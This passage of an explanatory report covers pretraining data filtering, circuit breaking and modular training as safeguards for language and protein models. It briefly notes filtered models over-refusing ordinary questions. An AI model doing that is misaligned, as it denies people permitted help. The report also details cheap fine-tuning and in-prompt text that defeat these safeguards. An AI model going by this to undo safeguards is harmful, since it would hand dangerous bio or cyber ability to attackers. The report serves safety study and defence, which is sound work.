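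|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 25 | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy knowledge, each answer scored separately | 25 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, an exam on 57 subjects | 25 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | – | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

On the harder proxy test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but they beat guessing on the multiple-choice test. There, the weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and the strong filter removed slightly less. The filtered models may have kept some proxy knowledge, or they may still have been finding clues in the answer options.

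The filter might also have made the models worse at exams in general by removing practice material. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the proxy questions, and the filtered one stayed about ten points behind, so the gap seems to come from missing knowledge rather than weaker exam skills.

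Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The model trained with the strong filter lost less than two points on MMLU, and the one trained with the weak filter lost almost nothing. The weak-filter model's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is little evidence that filtering improves models. The researchers were surprised that a model could be trained without nearly a tenth of the documents, many of them harmless, and still perform about as well. They concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

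That conclusion depends on who uses the model. Broad exams contain few questions about virology, and someone who works on viral vectors needs the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. Removing this proxy knowledge counts as a success for the filter, but the knowledge is harmless, and the model is less useful to that person without it.

The unfiltered model was also not very knowledgeable. The researchers could afford only enough training to get it past 50% on the full WMDP-Bio exam, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size from Meta, scores 72%. These experiments can't rule out that a model trained on much more text, or one that reasons better, might reconstruct more of what a filter removes.

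### Teaching the models what they had missed

The researchers also tested the filter by adversarially fine-tuning the model on the proxy papers, including those that experts had used to write the exam questions. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the model's parameters) and about 300 million tokens. Their survey of earlier work found no report of a longer attack of this kind on a safeguard for dual-use biology.

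The filtered models learned from the papers, but their scores remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's original score. The researchers had decided beforehand to compare this with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. It trains the model to scramble its internal activations when a dangerous subject comes up. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking suppressed proxy knowledge about as well as the filter did, but it failed early in the attack, and the model's scores returned to the unfiltered level.

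Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Companies often adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so they could disable such a safeguard without meaning to. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A circuit-broken model still contains the knowledge, and fine-tuning on ordinary text can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to be taught the subject.

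In summarising *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI claims only *resistance* to tampering, not *robustness*. It expects that someone with enough good data could eventually teach a filtered model the subject, and hopes that filtering will prevent people without such data from doing so.

How much protection that offers depends on the attacker's main obstacle. Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make, so they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Experts on truly dangerous material could be even harder to find.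 But the inference about data is an educated guess, because the researchers say nobody has established how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the results of training on it.

### Reading the answer instead of knowing it

The filter offered almost no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

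This reading test was easy because each abstract contained the answer and there were no misleading or irrelevant documents. A filtered model that had to search the web for itself might do worse. But the models tested had 6.9 billion parameters and only answered exam questions. The far more capable agents that now run searches and carry out long tasks could use a good source better.

Circuit breaking did better here, as models trained with it tended to answer wrongly even when the correct answer was in the prompt. Because the two defences fail against different attacks, the researchers applied both to the same model. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting some attacks that used prompts or altered the model's activations. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the relevant text, because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the text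 provides the knowledge that filtering removed.

The researchers also rewrote the proxy papers to be full of errors and added them to the training data, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information would be to add. This did not work. On one test, the models learned slightly more slowly from fine-tuning, but on other tests their proxy scores rose more often than they fell. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

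The reading result could be useful to a developer that hosts its own model. The researchers suggest training a model on filtered data and connecting it to a database of the missing material only when a trusted user is asking. The developer could then give vetted virologists more help without training a second copy, which O'Brien has proposed elsewhere, or building a model with removable parts like GRAM. It could also withdraw access at any time. However, members of the public could still paste in papers themselves, so the developer would need a classifier to stop them. The filtered models also did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on the reading test, so looking things up may be a poor substitute for background knowledge in real research.

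### Why the result matters most for open-weight models

Data exclusion matters most for open-weight models because their developers can't enforce classifiers and users can remove refusal training. Sometimes users don't need to remove it. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the open-weight predecessor of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at both tasks. But the gap between open and closed models has narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If a closed model needs classifiers today, an open-weight model with similar abilities may be only months away.

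A developer that releases the weights therefore has to compare an imperfect data filter with safeguards such as circuit breaking, which failed early in the same attack.

The benefit may not extend to every kind of harm. The researchers also attacked a smaller model that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered version, and some prompts worked better against it. The researchers' explanation is that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for *propensities*, such as a willingness to be insulting or to comply with a harmful request, because a model needs no special facts for those.

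*Deep Ignorance* did not test hacking, which is hard to place in this scheme because it depends on both specific facts and general programming skill.

### Tests since the original study

No larger public repeat of the biothreat experiment seems to have appeared by November 2026. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still cites Rathi and Radford, who used smaller models, as the most relevant work on how filtering changes with model size. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. That makes it more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but Moonshot's filter was for cybersecurity.

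The smaller studies have mixed results on how model size affects filtering's resistance to fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford found that filtering resisted fine-tuning better than an unlearning method did, and that this advantage grew with model size. But larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a result that looks much worse for filtering. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters without most medical texts, using medicine as a harmless stand-in, and then fine-tuned them on medical papers. The largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still hadn't caught up after 3,000 times as many tokens.

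Much of that difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their style and vocabulary, without it learning many facts. *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions, which depend more on facts. The models also differed in size and training. Both results can therefore be right, but 300 million tokens is not a general measure of how long the effect of filtering lasts.

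Glarou and Jaggi then tried to strengthen the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, which is 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 20 novels' worth of text. Its ability to predict general text hardly changed, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model with only a filter. Encouragingly, the benefit grew with model size.

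In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published a more direct challenge, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the released *Deep Ignorance* models and found that a short fine-tuning run could shrink or even reverse the filtered model's advantage. They argue that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. Their run lasted only 293 steps, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000. But it suggests that the original attack was not the strongest possible, a risk that *Deep Ignorance* lists among its limitations. The retest doesn't dispute the first finding, that the filtered models knew less before anyone tampered with them.

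### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026, O'Brien feared that the paper had been too optimistic. He wrote that it had focused mostly on showing what filtering could do and should have done more to show where filtering fails.

He now wants open-weight models that resist learning a dangerous subject after release and can't reason about it even when someone supplies text on it. He doesn't think developers can achieve this by scaling up known methods, because the necessary science is missing. He thinks aggressive filtering might work for a while, but not as models become more capable. He still thinks filtering is worth doing and complains that open-weight developers have barely begun.

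Moonshot's announcement worried him for this reason. He considers the reported drop in hacking ability weak, but the headlines said the company had curbed that ability.

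## Anthropic's removal experiments and more selective methods

The headline figure from Anthropic's own data exclusion experiment also needs careful interpretation. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that filtering out texts about CBRN weapons reduced a model's performance on harmful questions by 33%, but its score on those questions fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

### Choosing a filter for weapons texts

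The researchers needed documents with reliable labels to compare filters, but none existed, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmless documents, the model answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. For the harmful ones, a version without refusal training answered questions from WMDP, the exam whose biology section appears in *Deep Ignorance*.

Chen and colleagues count six classifiers, which fall into five kinds:

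- a small language model that they trained on labelled examples, like the classifiers on Anthropic's live services
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules and an instruction to flag documents that break them (they tried two sets of rules)
- a pair of models, one of them specialised in harmful documents, which flags a new document if the specialised model finds it much easier to predict than the other does
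- a very cheap classifier that looks at which words and pairs of words a document contains
- a list of weapons-related names, with a program that measures how densely a document mentions them

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules had the highest F1 score, 0.96. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a classifier catches more harmful documents and wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. The small trained model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole collection.

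The researchers then trained models on data filtered in three ways: with the small classifier alone, with the name list added, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. The name list made no consistent difference. The second step made the filtering worse, and models trained on that data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents in the first test. They chose the small classifier alone. Developers evidently have to train models to find out whether a filter works, which is much more expensive than scoring it on sample documents.

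### A third of a small lead

Random guessing scores about 25% on WMDP, so Chen and colleagues measured the effect from that level:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

In absolute terms, the filtered model answered 29 fewer questions correctly per 1,000. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true relative reduction could plausibly be between a quarter and two-fifths.

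Measuring from chance is reasonable, but it makes the result sound larger than it is, because the unfiltered model had learned so little. If a model either has learned an answer or guesses at random, this one had learned about 12% of the answers without filtering and 8% with it. The experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that had learned most of them.

At the filter threshold that produced the 33% figure, the researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, maths, or the chemistry and biology questions most at risk from an overly strict filter. But they had tried several thresholds, and this was one of the better results. They did not test whether fine-tuning or a document in the prompt would restore what the model had lost.

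This result is compatible with Wei's remark that removing texts directly about weapons had relatively small effects, though he did not say which experiments he meant. A supporter of data exclusion could cite the 33% from the same experiment. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored further above chance than the one in this experiment, and one filter removed about half of that lead.

### Filtering words instead of documents

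Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to avoid discarding whole documents over a few words. A model could then learn from everything on a web page about a water-saving greenhouse except a passing mention of salmonella. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove knowledge of medicine while preserving knowledge of biology.

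They tested two versions of the method. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical words as context, but training doesn't teach it to predict them. *Removal* also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from reading them.

Labelling every token by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They kept 600 features connected with medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this tool on the full collection would have taken too much computation,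 so they trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a word because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computer security.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering tokens with filtering documents on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less.

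### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report a *compute slowdown* on medicine of about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. To calculate the slowdown, they measured how well the filtered model predicted medical articles and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict them equally well:

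slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same result

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

Prediction improves slowly as computing increases, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not make the filtered model 7,000 times worse at medicine. If, for illustration, a model's prediction error fell by 10% with each tenfold increase in computing, a factor of 7,000 would be about 3.85 tenfold steps, and the filtered model's error would be 1/0.9³·⁸⁵, or 1.5 times the unfiltered model's. A slowdown of 30 would make the error 1.17 times as high. Token filtering still has a much larger effect in this example, but the difference is far smaller than the slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 suggest.

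The figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the largest model took roughly 870 times as much computing as the smallest ((1,800/61)² ≈ 870). An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computing would be smaller than any in that range.

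The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on American and Indian medical exams. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences, except that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. The token-filtered models also answered health questions in their own words, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A grading model judged their answers to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

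Token removal also withstood fine-tuning better. To bring the largest models back to the unfiltered level, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

### Refusing, and learning again

Removing medical knowledge from a model can make it harder to train the model to refuse medical questions, because it may have trouble recognising them. Models trained with document filtering learned to refuse, but they refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford think these models learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar words. That is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for finer rules, because the filtered models were poor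 at telling neurology from infectious disease.

Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text and makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

A more basic problem is that the classifier detects words about a subject, while the developer wants to remove whatever teaches the model a dangerous skill, which may include text that never mentions the subject. This could matter more in cybersecurity than in medicine if ordinary programming texts teach much of what an attacker needs.

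Rathi and Radford also found that filtering achieves most of its effect early in training. They infer that a developer could put the removed material back fairly efficiently for trusted users, as O'Brien proposes, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker. The expense matters less if the attacker is a government, which could probably afford it.

They recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards, and suggest that it could help classifiers. A model would need to reason at length to work out something it never learned, which would give a classifier more text in which to detect the danger. They did not test this idea.

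### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Developers using *knowledge localisation* keep sensitive texts in the training data but try to confine what the model learns from them to certain parameters. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a *gradient*, a list of small changes to all the model's parameters that would help it predict that text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of those changes depending on the text's topic. If virology texts can change only certain parameters, the model's knowledge of virology should collect there, and the developer can delete it afterwards.

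Gradient routing can also tolerate missed texts better than filtering can. If a virology paper gets past a filter, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved parameters have already begun to specialise in virology, so they tend to absorb much of what the model learns from an unlabelled paper. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) found very little leakage into the rest of the model in a test with artificial bilingual data. The paper's version of gradient routing also gave a better trade-off than filtering when used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, though it made training less efficient.

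GRAM, the method from AE Studio and Anthropic that can produce 16 versions of a model in one run, is a development of this idea. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model, next to a large core. Training then works as follows:

1. When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only half the time.
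2. When the text is general, training adjusts the core. In a fifth of these cases a random module also takes part, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
3. After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues measured the result as a *compute ratio*, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a subject as well as the tested model does. The ideal is 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes. GRAM came close to matching separate models trained on filtered data, and it produced five versions from one training run instead of five.

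When the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, GRAM did better than filtering, with a ratio for removed subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. A ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a slowdown of 1.7 (1/0.60), which is not directly comparable with the 7,000 figure because the two teams calculated their figures differently. The ordinary model in this experiment was also trained on only about 40 million tokens per subject, so it had little specialist knowledge to lose.

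GRAM also withstood a short fine-tuning attack much better than unlearning did. In a smaller test that used topics of children's stories as the "subjects", fine-tuning raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.84 to 0.98 with unlearning, which is almost a full recovery. The attack on the 800-million-parameter models used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers expect a longer attack to recover more.

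A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, then trained a separate *adapter* on each sensitive subject. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that the developer can attach or leave off. But unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when all were attached, which would matter for a user with permission for several subjects. The researchers don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

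### Different access without relying on classifiers

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, anyone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers can reach abilities meant for vetted users. With GRAM, Anthropic could give the public a version without the cybersecurity module, and a jailbreak could not retrieve knowledge held only in that module. Trusted users would get the same core with the module included. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* counts this ability to produce two models as an advantage over data filtering. A thief who copied the complete model would still get every module, unless the company stored the sensitive ones separately.

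Classifiers are therefore not the only way to treat users differently, at least for whole subjects. GRAM also handled many subjects at once in the children's story test, and its performance on retained topics held up as the number of modules grew from 4 to 20.

The distinctions that Anthropic's cyber rules require would be harder to make. Those rules allow log analysis and restrict exploit development, but both draw on knowledge of how attacks work. If that knowledge is in one module, removing the module makes the model worse at both. A developer could try to train separate modules for defence and attack, but it would have to label texts as one or the other, and the difference often lies in the user's purpose. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap a lot.

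Nobody has shown that GRAM works on a leading model. The largest version had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only one at that size. They don't know whether post-training would strengthen the separation or erode it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides some related evidence from models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its method adds two small adapters to each layer of a finished model and uses gradient routing during reinforcement learning. At the largest size, the adapters contain about 0.4% as many parameters as the original model. But the method targets unwanted behaviour that appears during that training, not knowledge the model already has.

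### Removing cyber skill

The evidence on cybersecurity is thin. The researchers trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on academic papers about security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, then measured how well the model predicted similar papers. They did not test whether any version of the model could find or exploit a vulnerability. Nearly all the program code was in the core's training data, so a model without the module might still be good at finding bugs.

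Other researchers have tried to remove cyber knowledge after training. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that causes a large drop in a model's performance on offensive questions from the cyber part of WMDP, with little damage elsewhere, so the model can still answer general computing questions. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls the results of adversarial tests "consistently negative" and concludes that researchers can't yet certify whether any unlearning method has removed knowledge or merely hidden it.

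Anthropic has tried to limit cyber skill in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. In its April 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but it did not describe the method or compare the model with a copy trained normally. ITPro took this to mean that the company had actively toned the model down, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

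The scores are compatible with a small effect. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 on a range of tests, but thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised its cyber ability as similar to its predecessor's. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. If general progress would otherwise have raised its cyber scores, Anthropic's efforts may have cancelled the gain. Alternatively, the efforts may have had no effect, and the model's other improvements may not have helped with these tasks. Opus 4.7 was well behind Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence about the experiment because Mythos Preview was a more capable model in general. According to Anthropic, the next version, Opus 4.8, was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests with safeguards off.

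Opus 5, from July 2026, offers a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and that its skill probably comes from general improvements. With safeguards off, it did much better than Opus 4.8:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets in which it found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
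| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages: share solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many programs as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended ones.

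A developer evidently can't keep cyber skill out of a strong model just by not teaching it hacking. Anthropic attributes the cyber skill of both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to general ability. Sonnet 5 solved only 3.3% of the simulated attacks, about a tenth as many as Opus 5. Neither model had targeted training, so the difference probably comes mostly from how capable they are overall.

This supports the view that offensive skill grows out of general programming ability, but it doesn't settle whether data exclusion would work. Declining to train a model on hacking tasks is a much smaller step than removing security texts from its pretraining data, which Anthropic does not claim to have done for Opus 5. The wider gap in exploitation means that selective removal might still work there. Writing a working exploit may depend on specialist techniques that a filter could remove from the data, while finding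 a bug may require little more than a good understanding of code. Or exploitation may be harder, in which case the next general improvement would close the gap. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 remained substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, but this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right either.

To separate them, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without security texts in its training data, and have both attack real software. The closest public comparison seems to be Moonshot's, which pitted Kimi K3.1 Pro against a similar version on the company's own test.

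## Protein and genome models, where data exclusion is the usual safeguard

*Protein language models* and *genome language models* learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20, one for each kind of amino acid, and DNA as a much longer string from an alphabet of four. The models train on millions of these strings by predicting missing letters, much as a chat model learns to predict words. Their developers usually rely on data exclusion, which Anthropic decided against for Claude.

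The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a genome model, on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It can write new DNA and estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. ESM3-open, a protein model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, designs new proteins from partial descriptions of their sequence, structure or function.

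### Why classifiers fit these models poorly

Developers of biological models typically release the weights, which rules out an enforceable classifier. Arc also published Evo 2's training code and data.

Even on a hosted service, a classifier would have little text from which to judge a user's purpose. A chat user has to describe the task in words, which may reveal its purpose, but a user of Evo 2 can enter a DNA sequence and get more DNA back. Software can compare the result with known dangerous sequences. However, *From prompts to genomes* points out that a designed sequence can work even if it differs widely from its known relatives, which makes this comparison less reliable.

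Some screening is still possible. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) reports that simple probes on Evo 2's activations, much like those Anthropic uses on Claude, could detect antibiotic resistance and bacterial virulence in DNA. A company that hosts its model can also refuse certain inputs. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the web server for the structure prediction model AlphaFold 3 refuses some viral proteins.

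Classifiers on chat models may offer another safeguard. RAND warns that AI agents could lower the expertise needed to misuse biological tools. If such an agent runs on a hosted service, a classifier there can screen the user's plain-language request, regardless of which biological model the agent uses.

### What the developers left out

The developers of Evo trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes their reason, which was to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". They deliberately excluded more than human viruses. The New York Times (2026) reports that they also left out similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi.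 They kept the genomes of *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria.

ESM3-open's developers removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* adds that they filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

Both exclusions had the intended effect. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses, and that attempts to make it produce pathogenic viral proteins gave "effectively random" sequences. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins.

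Data exclusion deprives virologists of a useful tool, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting these models may hold back vaccine design. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* states that technical and biosafety challenges have constrained the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology, and it introduces LucaVirus, a model built for viruses. Excluding data from one model can therefore give other developers a reason to build a model that includes it.

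### Adding the missing genomes back to Evo 2

Fine-tuning is a normal way to use an open genome model. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a look back at the model's first year, credits fine-tuning with helping the institute's researchers design working bacteriophages, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. In 2025, two teams tested whether fine-tuning would also restore what the developers had excluded.

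Black and colleagues used four high-end processors to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the publicly available genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. They kept 12 more genomes for testing and trained another copy on bacteriophages as a control.

*Perplexity* is roughly the number of letters the model is still choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and perfect prediction gives 1. On the 12 unseen genomes, median perplexity fell from 3.83 before fine-tuning to 3.55 after it, which is still close to guessing. The control copy reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. On the 110 genomes the model had trained on, its perplexity fell to 2.16, so it may mostly have memorised them.

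The researchers also tested the models on mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19, which was not in any copy's training data. Given one mutation that helps the virus escape antibodies and one that doesn't, the model fine-tuned on human viruses would identify the one that helps about 59% of the time. The original and the control did no better than chance. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, would be right about 80% of the time, so fine-tuning recovered much less ability than was already available. A general model might still help with tasks that have no specialized tool. The researchers did not test whether the model could design viruses.

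In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 on viral genomes for less than an hour on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. The model could then predict the genomes of an unseen viral species about as well as harmless DNA, provided that it had trained on close relatives. Its predictions improved much less for more distant relatives, and not significantly in one of the two virus families tested.

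Fine-tuning Evo 2 to predict the effects of mutations took more work, about 29 processor-hours, or a little over $100 at $4 an hour. This raised the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation was still weak, but it approached that of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's activations held usable information about mutations and virulence before any fine-tuning, so excluding data from training had not removed all of this information.

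Neither team had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they could show that fine-tuning improved the model but not how much of the lost ability it restored.

### Filtered and unfiltered protein models compared

In October 2026, researchers from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions published that comparison for protein models. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models with the ESM-2 design from scratch, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set had about 50 million proteins. Each of four filters removed everything that the narrower ones did, and more:

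| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, the researchers could afford only the two broadest filters and the unfiltered model.

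The models were tested on three tasks: filling in a missing amino acid, predicting how a mutation affects a protein, and predicting which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds. Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in missing amino acids in viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter reduced the probability the model gave the correct amino acid by about 15% on average. The narrowest filter reduced it by about 10%, although the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins.

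Filtering made only the two largest models clearly worse at predictions about mutations in viral proteins. The correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.068 in the model with 650 million parameters and by 0.124 in the one with 3 billion. Accuracy at predicting contacts fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in models with 150 million parameters or more.

The effect of filtering grew with model size because filtered models improved less as they got larger. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the version trained without viruses. On non-viral mutations, the two versions gained almost exactly the same amount. This matches Rathi and Radford's result with text.

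Filtering caused almost no loss on harmless tasks, if "harmless" means non-viral. It hardly changed how well the models filled in non-viral proteins, and the two largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts in them. As in *Deep Ignorance*, any capability that a vaccine researcher loses is counted as a success for the filter.

The average loss also hides large differences between viruses. Six of the 31 viral mutation tests concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but they account for more than half of the total drop at 3 billion parameters. Filtering made almost no difference on nine tests from the family that includes influenza. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were best at filling in amino acids for retroviruses. The researchers note that ESM-2 is relatively poor with viral proteins in general, so filtering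 might have a larger effect on a better model.

### What it cost to undo the filter

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. At every size, average performance on filling in amino acids and predicting mutations returned to the unfiltered level within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of what the models had originally trained on. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100 and cost at most $79. The models did not fully recover on every individual test, and the fine-tuning made them slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

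The cost of undoing the filter by fine-tuning rose with model size. Larger models learned faster from each step, but they had more to catch up on. By the same calculation, undoing the filter on the 650-million-parameter model would have cost about $15. The researchers think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to size, it would reach up to about $8,000 for a protein model with 300 billion parameters, which many small laboratories could afford.

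Even training on permitted data restored some of the ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on harmless text did not have this effect.

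The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured its skill with viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm. They also trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 developers. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it.

### Easier to remove than text, and easier to restore

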